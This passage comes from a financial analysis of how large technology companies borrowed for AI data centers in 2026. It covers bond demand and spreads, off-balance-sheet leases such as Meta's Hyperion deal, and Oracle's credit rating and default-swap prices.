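The hyperscalers' cover ratio fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July, according to Apollo (2026). Ma reported that the ratio for investment-grade bonds in general fell by only about half a point over the same months, so investors were turning away from these companies in particular.

Amazon's July sale had a cover ratio of 2.5, which doesn't necessarily contradict Apollo's figure. Apollo measures the ratio for each maturity within a sale, and an average of those can be lower than the ratio for the whole sale. The ratio also depends on when orders are counted. Orders usually peak early and then shrink as the company narrows the spread and some investors drop out. The figures for Alphabet's August sale and both of Meta's sales are peaks, so they make demand look stronger than a count taken at the end would.

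Demand recovered quickly by any measure. A month after Amazon's sale, Alphabet received orders worth 4.6 times the amount it needed. 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026) puts Meta's ratio in November at 3.9 and describes it as typical of the year's peaks for large technology bond sales.

Part of the recovery came from higher yields, which a cover ratio doesn't capture. In September the insurance broker Aon sold $13.5 billion of bonds and received $65 billion of orders, a cover ratio of 4.8. Alphabet's ratio was similar, but it had needed a large concession (extra yield over its existing bonds) to complete its sale, according to research by the bank BNY that Reuters cited. Demand for Aon's bonds was so strong that the spread on its 30-year bonds fell by 35 basis points during the sale.

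### What the companies have to pay

On November 5 the average spread was about 148 basis points for investment-grade AI bonds and 77 for the rest of the market, according to Bank of America data reported by MarketWatch. In September the figures had been about 115 and 78, but the 115 came from Goldman, which may track different companies. Stocks also fell very heavily on November 5, and AI bonds tend to have longer maturities than others, which widens their average spread. The gap of 71 basis points therefore overstates the penalty for being an AI company, though probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

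Individual companies' bonds show how much the price of borrowing has changed.

| Borrower | Earlier spread, in basis points | Spread in latest sale, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 10-year | 5 (existing bonds, January 2026) | 65 (October 29) |
| Alphabet, longest bond | 107 (50-year, November 2025) | 130 (40-year, August 6) |
| Meta, longest bond | about 130 (April 2026) | 220 (30-year, November 3) |

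If Treasury yields had not changed, a 90-basis-point rise in the spread would have cost a buyer of Meta's long bonds in April about 11% of the bonds' value. That is more than three years of the extra yield Meta paid over Treasuries, even at the new, wider spread. Barron's warned of this loss in January, and it happened without any missed payment.

Microsoft's new ten-year notes yield 5.55%, compared with 4.22% for its ten-year bonds in January. Higher Treasury yields, which raised costs for every borrower, account for 0.73 percentage points of the increase, and Microsoft's wider spread over Treasuries accounts for the other 0.60. The comparison slightly exaggerates the change in spread, because new bonds usually have to yield more than old ones. Microsoft's older 4.5% bonds due in 2057 had a spread of 0.74 points that week, while its new bonds due in 2056 had a spread of 0.95 points.

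Microsoft paid 65 basis points over Treasuries, less than the 85 it paid in 2017 on ten-year bonds sold to help pay for LinkedIn. Spreads were wider across the whole market in 2017, so this is a weak sign of confidence in 2026. But it suggests that 65 basis points is far from a distressed level, and that January's spread of 5 basis points was more unusual.

### Why funds run out of room for one company

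Many bond funds and insurers limit how much they lend to one borrower. Suppose a $10 billion fund can hold at most 2% of its assets, or $200 million, in one company's debt. It owns $150 million of Meta's bonds and $40 million of bonds from the vehicle that financed Meta's Louisiana data center. If the manager treats the vehicle as a separate borrower, the fund can buy another $50 million of Meta's bonds. If the manager counts both as exposure to Meta, it can buy only $10 million.

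Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters that some institutions were nearing their limits once they added up debt in this way. A fund that has reached its limit can't buy more, even at a higher yield. The company then has to sell to investors who still have room, and they may want a lower price because they were less keen on the bonds. Funds can also make room by selling older bonds. In July traders were selling existing bonds from Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle to buy new ones, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI debt just hit $350bn*.

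Microsoft's wider spread seems to come from competition with similar bonds. An investor who could earn 130 basis points over Treasuries from Alphabet had little reason to accept much less from Microsoft. Limits on single borrowers can't explain the spread, because Microsoft had not sold bonds in the US for nine years and few funds can have owned too many of them.

Microsoft's higher credit rating gives it only a small advantage in that competition. AAA and AA companies are both very unlikely to default, so expected losses on their bonds differ by only a few basis points a year. Most of the spread on these bonds depends on how much the whole industry is likely to borrow.

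InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026) reports that Microsoft initially offered a spread of up to 135 basis points on its 40-year bonds, about the same as on comparable bonds from Alphabet and Amazon. Companies usually narrow the spread when orders are strong. The final spread on Microsoft's 30-year bonds was 95 basis points, so its 40-year bonds probably ended well below 135. Microsoft's AAA rating still lowered its borrowing costs, but by less than it would have in January.

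Russell Brownback of BlackRock told Reuters that some companies rated AA were paying spreads close to those of BBB companies. According to the publication Chief Investment Officer, John Queen of Capital Group had seen AA and A bonds trade at BBB levels or even at BB, which is junk. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management attributes the wider spreads on Meta's and Alphabet's bonds to expectations of further borrowing rather than weak finances.

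Supply explains Meta's borrowing costs less well. Meta sold about $40 billion of dollar bonds in 2026, compared with Amazon's $62 billion, yet had to pay much more. Its 30-year spread was also 125 basis points wider than Microsoft's had been five days earlier. Supply alone would not produce such a large difference, so investors must also have had doubts about Meta itself. In September, Torsten Slok of Apollo concluded that investors were reassessing the finances of hyperscalers as a group, because the price of credit default swaps had risen for them but not for banks.

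### Borrowing in other currencies and in private

As dollar investors tired of their bonds, the companies looked for lenders in other currencies. According to The Next Web, hyperscalers sold no foreign-currency bonds in 2024. In 2025, Alphabet's two euro sales made up about 14% of the five companies' bonds. By November 2026, foreign currencies accounted for about $81 billion, or 27% of Goldman's total. Amazon and Alphabet each raised roughly $35 billion this way. Alphabet has borrowed in euros, sterling, yen, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars.

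A company that needs dollars can borrow in euros. It can exchange the euros for dollars and agree with a bank to swap the payments, so that it pays the bank dollar interest and receives the euros it owes bondholders. Or it can pay the interest from its sales in Europe. In either case it reaches insurers and pension funds that rarely buy dollar bonds. Borrowing abroad does less to get around the limits of large global fund managers, who probably count a company's debt in all currencies toward the same limit.

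Meta's first euro sale, on November 4, raised €9 billion and drew €53 billion of orders, according to 정's *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* (2026). The previous record for orders in a European corporate bond sale was €31 billion, set by the brewer AB InBev in 2016. 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026) adds that Meta offered a clearly wider spread than similar companies, and the yield attracted investors who were wary of AI.

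Europe's bond market is smaller, so American companies could saturate it faster. Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers to borrow €50 billion in euros in 2026, which would make them a larger source of eurozone corporate debt than French companies. The Next Web argues that European businesses with no connection to AI could pay more to borrow as a result.

Private lenders are the other main source of credit. Bank of America expects all AI-related borrowing in credit markets to rise about 31% in 2027, to $685 billion, with almost all of the increase from private credit. Companies can also sell shares. Days before its November bond sales, Meta expanded plans for an equity raise that could reach $97.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale to fund AI expansion* (2026). That is almost twice what Meta raised from bonds in the whole year.

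### Did buyers run out, or ask for more?

Saying that the bond market is struggling to absorb AI debt can mean that there are not enough buyers, or that buyers want a higher yield. Orders rose sharply when Alphabet offered a concession in August, and again when Meta offered Europeans a wide spread in November, which would not have happened if buyers had run out. Moran said investors still had cash. Brill points out that yields on investment-grade bonds are higher than they have been for about 80% of the past decade, which attracts insurers and other buyers who care more about total income than about the spread.

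Successful sales can overstate investors' willingness to lend, because companies and their banks choose the timing, size and price. If investors had been less willing in September, the companies might have waited. That could explain the 12 weeks without a large sale, although the companies may also have had enough cash from the summer.

Trading after a sale is a better test of how much demand was left over. Spreads on Microsoft's new bonds widened by 2 or 3 basis points after the sale. If the order book had measured demand accurately, investors who wanted three more bonds for each one they received would have bought them the next day and narrowed the spread. This is one imperfect example, because poor results from Amazon and Intel had upset the market. But Elfner said a number of hyperscaler bonds had traded poorly after their sales. The companies found enough buyers at the interest rates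 they paid, but probably few more.

The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the claim that buyers wanted to be paid more. Some funds ran out of room to buy more of the bonds, which is one reason spreads widened, but the market as a whole did not. JPMorgan's strategists described the wider spreads in July as investors trying to "rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance."

Higher borrowing costs have done little to discourage the borrowers. An extra 71 basis points on all $296 billion would cost them about $2.1 billion a year, compared with nearly $800 billion of capex. Wider spreads alone are therefore unlikely to bring bond supply back into line with demand, unless they become several times wider or shareholders object to the borrowing.

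### What the banks expect in 2027

Goldman expects hyperscalers to borrow $440 billion in 2027, about 50% more than they had borrowed by early November 2026. It warns that access to the market will probably be "somewhat uneven across issuers" and will depend on investors' mood. Bank of America forecasts almost no growth in public bonds. The two forecasts may be compatible because the banks count different things. Hyperscalers could sell more bonds while other AI companies sell fewer, or Goldman's total could include some private debt.

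If Goldman is right and the companies raise 73% of the money in dollars, as they did in 2026, they would sell about $320 billion of dollar bonds. Amanda Lynam estimated in August that they had room for about $510 billion more before they matched the largest banks, and Microsoft and Meta used $40 billion of that in the autumn. Another $320 billion would use about two-thirds of the remaining room in a single year, and very few of their existing bonds mature in 2027 to free up more.

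Slower construction would ease the pressure on the bond market. Oliver Chambers, a portfolio manager at Clark Capital, told MarketWatch that AI borrowing could start 2027 at a more moderate pace while investors worked out what the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections meant for data centers. He expected the companies to build as many data centers in the end, but a delay would give their revenue time to catch up. It could also raise the price of the bonds they have already sold, since investors would have fewer new bonds to buy.

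## How much is owed off the balance sheet?

Microsoft sold almost no bonds in 2025 and only $25 billion in 2026. But *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a research newsletter's study of company filings, found that by mid-2026 Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, more than any other hyperscaler. Its bond sales therefore leave out most of what it had promised to pay.

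A hyperscaler that needs a data center can sell bonds and build one, or it can sign a long lease with a developer who borrows to build it. Either way, lenders rely on the hyperscaler's payments to get their money back, but the developer's debt doesn't appear in the hyperscaler's bond total. Lichtenberg reported that the Federal Reserve wrote that such leases let strong companies support weaker borrowers "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the strong ones.

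PIMCO found that the hyperscalers' future leases rose from $675 billion at the end of February 2026 to $822 billion a few months later. The $147 billion increase was more than the $136 billion of index-eligible bonds the companies had sold in the year to that point, though the comparison overstates the growth in leases because the lease figure includes decades of rent.

### Meta's Louisiana data center

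The best-documented case is Hyperion, a data center campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta put the campus into a joint venture, in which funds managed by Blue Owl Capital took an 80% stake. Meta (2025) expected the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment to cost about $27 billion. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion.

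The $27 billion does not cover the chips. The campus will start with two gigawatts of computing, according to the property news site Bisnow. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware would cost about another $60 billion.

The Blue Owl side borrowed through Beignet Investor, the special purpose vehicle, which sold $27.3 billion of bonds. PIMCO was a leading buyer, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The bonds exceed the building cost covered by Blue Owl's 80% share (about $21.6 billion), probably because bondholders are also owed more than three years of interest before any rent arrives.

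Beignet's bondholders have no direct claim on Meta. They depend on Meta's promises to the venture, including rent. Meta will lease the whole campus for four years at a time. *Study*, from the investment newsletter findvalue23, gives the start date as June 1, 2029 and describes five such periods, which would end just as the bonds mature in May 2049. If construction runs late, Meta must still pay the full rent and gets credits that it recovers gradually. It also covers cost overruns beyond 105% of the budget.

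Bisnow points out that four years is short for this kind of lease, which normally lasts at least ten. Few investors would lend until 2049 to a landlord whose only tenant could leave in 2033. So Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up part of the loss if it leaves and the campus has lost value. The guarantee covers the first 16 years, including all four dates on which Meta could decline to renew.

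Suppose Meta leaves after eight years, when the guaranteed value is $20 billion and the campus is worth only $12 billion to anyone else. Meta then pays the venture $8 billion, which the venture can use, along with the campus, to repay the bondholders. (These amounts are invented. The real guarantee applies only under certain conditions and has a cap, which Cape Fear Advisors puts at $28 billion.) Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI had collapsed, and the campus would then be worth little to other tenants. So the right to leave is worth much less than a four-year lease suggests, and the bondholders are lending mostly on Meta's credit.

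S&P, the only agency to rate the bonds, gave them an A+, one step below Meta's own rating. They still paid 225 basis points over Treasuries. Two weeks later, Meta sold its own 30-year bonds at a spread of 98 basis points, according to Eufinger and Sakasai's *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*. The difference costs about $350 million a year at first on $27.3 billion. The price of the Beignet bonds rose about 10% when trading began, so investors apparently thought the yield was generous for what was close to a loan to Meta.

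### Why Meta's accounts leave out the bonds

Under US accounting rules, a company must include a vehicle's debts in its own accounts if it controls the vehicle. A company controls a vehicle like Beignet, whatever the size of its ownership stake, if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and stands to gain or lose a significant amount from those results.

Meta's annual report for 2025 puts its maximum exposure at $45.95 billion, well above the value of the bonds, according to *Hyperion irony* (2026), a column in the capital markets magazine IFR. Since Meta clearly could lose a significant amount, the accounting depends on whether it also has power over the venture. Meta says it does not. This is debatable, because Meta manages the construction and the property. But decisions about selling the campus or finding another tenant may matter more to the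 venture's results, and Blue Owl could control those.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the company's conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for areas that required difficult judgment. EY called this one "especially challenging". IFR argues that other companies can't rely on the deal as a template, since another auditor might decide a similar case differently.

Different rules keep Meta's other promises off its balance sheet.

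| Obligation | Why Meta records no liability | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Beignet's $27.3 billion of bonds | Meta says it does not control the venture | A finding that Meta does control it |
| Rent for the first four years | The lease has not begun | The campus is ready for Meta to use |
| Rent for the next 16 years | Meta can decline to renew | Renewal becomes reasonably certain |
| Guarantee of the campus's value | Meta considers a payment "not probable" | A payment becomes probable |

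IFR asks how the deal can be off the balance sheet when Meta is so clearly at risk. It can be because a balance sheet isn't meant to list every possible loss. Bond investors still need to know about those losses, and have to look for them in the notes to the accounts.

### When a lease becomes a liability

A company that has signed a lease on an unfinished data center discloses the future rent in a note, usually as a single total. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), the note in its filing for March 2026, gives $182.88 billion for leases that had not yet begun. They start between 2026 and 2036 and last up to 30 years. By the end of June the total was $278.99 billion, and in July Meta signed about $68 billion more, according to BTW Media. Together, the two increases added $164 billion in four months, about four times the value of the dollar bonds Meta sold in 2026.

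When the landlord hands over the building, the lease begins and the company records a liability. This liability is smaller than the total in the note because the company discounts future rent to its present value. For a 20-year lease at $1 billion a year, the note would show $20 billion. At a discount rate of 6%, the liability on the first day would be about $11.5 billion. The company also records an asset of about the same size for the right to use the building.

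Comparing leases with bonds requires the same adjustment. If a company borrowed $11.5 billion at 6% and repaid it in equal installments over 20 years, it would also pay $20 billion in total, but a tally of bond debt would include only the $11.5 billion. Adding undiscounted rent to that tally would therefore count the interest implied in the leases but not the interest on the bonds.

A note can also understate a commitment, because it normally leaves out renewals that the company is free to decline. For Hyperion, it would include only four years of rent, one-fifth of what the bondholders hope Meta will pay. In February, Moody's criticized the "limitations" of hyperscalers' disclosures in an opinion that referred to the Hyperion deal.

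Besides leases, Meta's notes list $237.67 billion of contracts that it could not cancel as of the end of March, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and network equipment. About $90 billion of that was due by the end of 2027. Meta had separately agreed to buy up to $14.72 billion of computing capacity from a cloud provider if the provider could not sell it to someone else.

### Why estimates range from $65 billion to $3 trillion

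Published totals for off-balance-sheet commitments vary even more than the bond totals, mainly because some include only leases while others include almost everything the companies have agreed to buy.

| Source | What it includes | Companies | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eufinger and Sakasai | Off-balance-sheet financing, such as the Hyperion deal | Hyperscalers | about $65 billion |
| PIMCO | Leases not yet begun, undiscounted | Hyperscalers | $822 billion |
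| Moody's | Debt-like commitments, including more than $820 billion for data centers under construction | Hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion |
| Nikkei | Leases and long-term purchases of chips and servers | Five US technology companies | $1.65 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Leases not yet begun, purchase contracts and guarantees, undiscounted | The five hyperscalers, Broadcom and Nvidia | more than $3 trillion |

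The Moody's and Nikkei figures come from *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever* (Ma, 2026). The part of Moody's total that covers unfinished data centers nearly equals PIMCO's $822 billion, so the two probably count mostly the same leases.

Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper, found that this "hidden debt" had grown eightfold in four years and now exceeded the $1.35 trillion of debt on the companies' books. The $1.35 trillion seems too high. Brill's figures imply that the five hyperscalers owed about $765 billion in November 2026, so Nikkei must have included other liabilities, perhaps leases that had already begun. The commitments are more than twice the lower figure, but neither comparison is very informative if they include decades of undiscounted rent.

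The $3 trillion figure comes from "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", a new section in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 13, 2026. It covers seven companies up to the middle of the year and consists of more than $1 trillion of leases that had not begun and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, in which the buyer owes the money even if it doesn't take the goods. The same seven companies had about $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets. (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that they had passed that level by midyear, whereas Fed governor Michael Barr expected them to pass it by the end of the year.)

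The Fed warned that its figures for leases and contracts are "not directly comparable" with debt. Barr called the total a "potential maximum nominal value", meaning it includes guarantees the companies may never have to pay and does not discount payments that are decades away.

Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion:

- $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, including $707 billion at Alphabet for supplies, energy and content, and $279 billion at Nvidia
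- $1.14 trillion of leases that had not begun
- $115 billion of guarantees for other companies, counted at their maximum

Moltzen describes the Fed's $3 trillion as "leases and guarantees", which leaves out the largest part. Guarantees are about 4% of the rebuilt total. Without Nvidia's contracts and guarantees and Broadcom's guarantees, at most $2.9 trillion remains for the five hyperscalers.

The Fed's total also counts some money twice. Meta, for example, has agreed to rent computing power from Amazon, so what Meta owes under that contract is revenue for Amazon, which is also in the total. Nvidia's contracts with its suppliers probably cover parts of chips that the hyperscalers have already ordered. Many of the purchase contracts are for equipment already included in capex forecasts, so adding the $3 trillion to those forecasts would count that equipment twice as well.

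Leases are the most useful part of the total for a bond investor. A lease commits the company to decades of payments, often to a landlord who has borrowed against them, while an order for chips is mostly a promise to spend money soon on something the company will then own. If the $1.14 trillion of leases all lasted 20 years with level rents, they would add about $650 billion of liabilities when they began. That is much less than $3 trillion, but it would nearly double the debt of the five hyperscalers.

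### What leases do to a leverage ratio

Suppose a company has EBITDA of $100 billion and debt of $50 billion, for a leverage ratio of 0.5. It signs 20-year leases on new data centers with a present value of $100 billion. The rent is $8.7 billion a year at a 6% discount rate. The table covers two cases, one where the new data centers bring in nothing and one where they bring in $15 billion a year before rent.

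| | Before the leases begin | Data centers bring in nothing | Data centers bring in $15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Lease liability | none | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| EBITDA before rent | $100 billion | $100 billion | $115 billion |
| EBITDA after rent | $100 billion | $91.3 billion | $106.3 billion |
| Debt divided by EBITDA after rent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
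| Debt and leases divided by EBITDA before rent | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

If the data centers do well, the ratio that excludes leases improves slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47, while the ratio that includes them more than doubles. Before the leases begin, both ratios are 0.5, even though the company has already promised to pay the rent.

The ratio also depends on whether "leases worth one year's EBITDA" refers to the present value or to the total in the note. If the note shows $100 billion of undiscounted rent, the liability is about $57 billion, and including leases raises the ratio to about 1.1 instead of 1.5.

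The hyperscalers as a group are in a similar position. PIMCO's total of $822 billion in undiscounted leases is almost exactly one year of the five companies' EBITDA, by Brill's figures. Discounted in the same way, those leases would raise the group's leverage ratio from 0.93 to about 1.5. That is still about half the average for investment-grade companies, so the leases alone don't overturn the case for the strongest borrowers. The effect is more serious for Oracle, which started with much more debt.

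The leases matter more if earnings fall. If this company's EBITDA halved to $50 billion, its leverage ratio would rise to 3, compared with 1 for the same company without leases. It could still pay its $2.5 billion of interest and $8.7 billion of rent, but EBITDA would be only about 4.5 times those fixed payments, compared with 20 times without the leases.

### Ordinary rent or hidden debt?

"Hidden debt" is a misleading name for most of these commitments, which are legal and which the companies publish every quarter. Ma notes that much of the total will move onto the balance sheet as data centers open. A retailer with a 20-year lease on a shop doesn't usually think of itself as owing 20 years of rent today, since it expects the shop to earn the money. Similarly, a hyperscaler gets a data center for its rent, and can use the computing power or sell it to customers.

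Meta had little need to disguise its borrowing. IFR points out that the company had room to borrow more and could have paid a lower interest rate on its own bonds. Meta says the short leases give it "long-term strategic flexibility". That flexibility has some value, since the guarantee is capped and Meta could walk away from a bad investment for less than the full cost. Moody's saw no imminent threat to the hyperscalers' investment-grade ratings, even after counting $1.2 trillion of commitments.

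Rent is much harder to cut than capex, which optimists expect the companies to reduce if AI disappoints. A company with a 20-year lease has to keep paying, find another tenant or negotiate its way out. Meta owes rent at Hyperion even if the buildings are late. Leases can also put bondholders at a disadvantage in a bankruptcy, because the company has to pay rent on any data center it wants to keep using but can stop paying interest on its unsecured bonds.

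Investors who compare companies by bonds outstanding or by debt to EBITDA can also easily miss these commitments, because neither measure includes a lease that begins in 2029. The Fed concluded that the companies' exposure to a downturn may be "substantially larger" than their recorded liabilities suggest. That seems right, though the $3 trillion is a poor measure of the difference.

The guarantees deserve more attention than their 4% share suggests, because guarantors would tend to have to pay when they could least afford to. In August 2026, after the period the Fed's data covers, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at a data center campus in Ohio that SB Energy is developing and where OpenAI is a tenant. This nearly doubled the seven companies' guarantees, to $220 billion. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years, and Nvidia must pay if a tenant becomes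 insolvent or fails to pay its rent. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, demand for AI chips would probably be weak too, so Nvidia would have to pay while its own sales were falling.

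## Is the weakness confined to Oracle?

OpenAI owes about half of Oracle's contracted revenue, and Oracle was the most indebted of the five hyperscalers before the AI boom began. By December 2026 Oracle's bonds yielded as much as junk, although all three large rating agencies still rated it investment grade. Whether other hyperscalers' bonds could weaken in the same way depends on how much of the trouble comes from Oracle's own finances.

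### From the OpenAI contract to BBB-

When Oracle disclosed its $300 billion contract with OpenAI in September 2025, its shares jumped 36%. Two weeks later it sold $18 billion of bonds.

The cost of serving the contract became clearer in December. Oracle's capex for the quarter was about $12 billion, compared with the $8.25 billion analysts expected, according to Fortune (2025). Oracle also disclosed $248 billion of data center leases that had not yet begun. If those leases last 20 years, their present value at a 6% discount rate is about $142 billion, well above the $100 billion of long-term borrowings then on Oracle's balance sheet. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, said the company was committed to keeping its investment-grade rating.

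In January 2026 the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan, which owned Oracle bonds, sued the company and several investment banks. It alleged that Oracle had failed to disclose how much debt it would need, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The case matters more for disclosure than for solvency. Even paying buyers 10% of the whole September bond sale would cost Oracle $1.8 billion.

On February 1 Oracle announced that it would raise up to $50 billion in 2026, about half of it from shareholders. The next day it received record orders for $25 billion of bonds, after its debt had traded like junk for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). Bank of America thought the plan helped other borrowers too, because investors now knew how much Oracle would sell. Spreads on Meta's bonds narrowed by about three basis points that day, Fortune (2026)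 reported. Tom Murphy of Columbia Threadneedle told IFR that the plan had removed the threat hanging over Oracle, "at least for 2026."

Oracle did not keep to its borrowing plan for 2026. In March it repeated that it expected to sell no more bonds that year than the plan allowed. By the end of August it had raised the plan's full $50 billion: $25 billion from bonds, $5 billion from preferred shares that convert into common stock, and $20 billion from common stock. In November it returned to the market for another $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of stock. Its shares had already fallen 9% in June when it revealed plans for more debt, even though its earnings beat forecasts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle’s AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (2026).

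S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB- on July 9. It cited rising capex, an uncertain path to profit, fast-changing competition and heavy dependence on a few customers, according to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* that S&P expected Oracle's free cash flow to fall from about −$24 billion in fiscal 2026 to about −$42 billion in fiscal 2027, which ends in May. About half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted revenue was due from OpenAI.

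The table combines figures from Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its September results and Scott (2026), in *Credit Markets Brand Oracle*.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Quarter to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $20.8 billion | $32.0 billion | $23 billion |
| Capex | $21.2 billion | $55.7 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$0.4 billion | −$23.7 billion | −$5.4 billion |
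| Interest expense | $3.6 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

Oracle's cash from operations makes its latest quarter look better than it was. That cash exceeded revenue, which was only $19.3 billion (Oracle, 2026), so some of it was probably advance payment for computing power Oracle has yet to provide. Still, revenue from renting out computing power rose 121% from a year earlier, and operating income was nearly five times interest expense.

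### Should Oracle already be rated junk?

Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, thinks S&P's own numbers don't support its decision to keep Oracle at investment grade (Koharki, 2026). S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise 412% from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2028 and its revenue to rise only 239%. Free cash flow is negative in three of those years. S&P had to raise its forecast of fiscal 2027 capex from $60 billion to $95 billion after talking to the company, and its analysts described themselves as "playing catch up".

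S&P's analysts accept much of this. On a July 13 call, they said Oracle's credit measures were not investment grade at the time, and that Oracle and SpaceX were "no doubt outliers". They kept the rating because they expect the AI contracts to produce cash in their third, fourth and fifth years.

A simplified contract shows why the timing matters. Suppose Oracle spends $30 billion on chips, then earns $10 billion a year from the customer, after running costs, for five years. Ignoring interest, Oracle is $20 billion behind after one year, breaks even after three and finishes $20 billion ahead. A rating based only on the first year would make this profitable contract look like a loss. But if the customer stops paying after two years, Oracle loses $10 billion, less whatever it can earn from the used chips. S&P's rating therefore depends on whether OpenAI can pay several years from now.

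One of Koharki's arguments is weaker. He notes that S&P expects Oracle's interest costs to rise 271%, much less than its debt, and concludes that S&P must be assuming Oracle's interest rate will fall. The average rate would have to fall by more than a quarter. But accounting could explain some of the gap, since companies can add interest paid during construction to the cost of a building instead of reporting it as an expense. Koharki is right that Oracle's actual borrowing costs are rising. Its 20-year bonds paid 6.55% in February and 8.65% in November, and higher Treasury yields explain only about a third of the increase.

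His best argument concerns S&P's warning that the rating could come under pressure if Oracle doesn't have positive free cash flow in 2028. In September, Oracle's chief financial officer declined to tell analysts when free cash flow would turn positive. By November, the company expected the AI business to fund itself by fiscal 2029, according to Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). That seems to be a year later than S&P requires.

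Oracle also told investors that its cash and the November fundraising would be enough until then. It had $36 billion of cash at the end of August, so the fundraising brought the total to about $56 billion. If S&P's forecast is right, Oracle will use about $37 billion over the rest of fiscal 2027, and it will pay more than $4 billion in dividends. That leaves about $15 billion for fiscal 2028, before Oracle repays any maturing debt. The plan works if fiscal 2028 is close to break-even, but it has little room for another increase in capex.

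On November 2 Moody's kept Oracle at Baa2, one step above S&P's rating, but with a negative outlook. It put free cash flow for the twelve months to August at −$35 billion, probably after dividends, and debt at more than four times EBITDA. It thought the whole AI project could cost more than $500 billion, including chips and leased buildings. Fitch rated Oracle BBB with a stable outlook in February, according to IFR.

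Oracle's present finances fit a junk rating, as S&P nearly concedes. The case for investment grade rests on a forecast that is reasonable only if OpenAI pays Oracle.

### Could Oracle pay its lenders without OpenAI?

OpenAI will owe Oracle more each year than its current annual revenue, and OpenAI has grown more slowly than expected. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for users and revenue. Oracle's shares fell about 5% before the market opened, and shares in SoftBank, which owned 13% of OpenAI, fell 9.9%, according to Invezz's *Oracle stock falls as OpenAI reportedly misses targets; $300B deal in focus* (2026). On December 4 Oracle's shares fell another 7.8% after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%.

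A rough test is to imagine Oracle with only the business it had before most of the AI spending. In fiscal 2025 that business produced $20.8 billion of operating cash flow after interest. Interest now costs about $2 billion a year more. If Oracle could find nobody else to use the buildings, rent on $248 billion of leases would add about $12 billion a year over 20 years. That would leave about $6 billion a year, or about $2 billion if the leases lasted only 15 years.

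Oracle could therefore probably keep paying interest and rent if it stopped building and its software business held up. But $6 billion a year is very little compared with the $129.5 billion it owed in May 2026. It would have to sell new bonds to repay old ones just after its largest customer had failed.

### How to read the price of default insurance

Many reports on Oracle quote the price of a five-year credit default swap (CDS), a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. In late October 2026 the price for Oracle was about 275 basis points, so a buyer paid $2.75 a year to insure $100 of debt.

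Traders usually assume that bondholders recover 40% of their money in a default, so the seller would have to pay $60. The seller breaks even if the yearly chance of default is 2.75 ÷ 60, or about 4.6%. Over five years, that adds up to a chance of roughly 20%. In general:

chance of default within five years ≈ 1 − e^(−5 × price ÷ (1 − recovery rate))

| Date | Company | CDS price, in basis points | Implied chance of default in five years |
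|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, before the autumn rise | Oracle | about 50 | 4% |
| November 17, 2025 | Oracle | 80 | 6% |
| December 2025 | Oracle | about 142 | 11% |
| March 27, 2026 | Oracle | 198 | 15% |
| Late October 2026 | Oracle | about 275 | 20% |
| Late October 2026 | Meta | 116 | 9% |
| December 4, 2026 | Oracle | 385 | 27% |

The first price is what the London hedge fund Altana Wealth paid, according to The Star's *AI boom sparks Big Tech debt fears, derivatives market surges*. The November 2025 price comes from Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025), and the March price from 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. The latest price, a record, comes from Eastmoney's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026). Data firms collect quotes from different dealers, so their prices can differ. On November 25, Oracle's price was reported as 356 by one source and 377 by another.

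The implied chance of default depends heavily on the recovery rate. If Oracle's bondholders would get back 60%, the December price implies a 38% chance of default, because the seller would pay out less in a default. If they would get back only 16%, as holders of failed telecom bonds did in 2002, the same price implies about 20%.

### Why the price overstates the danger

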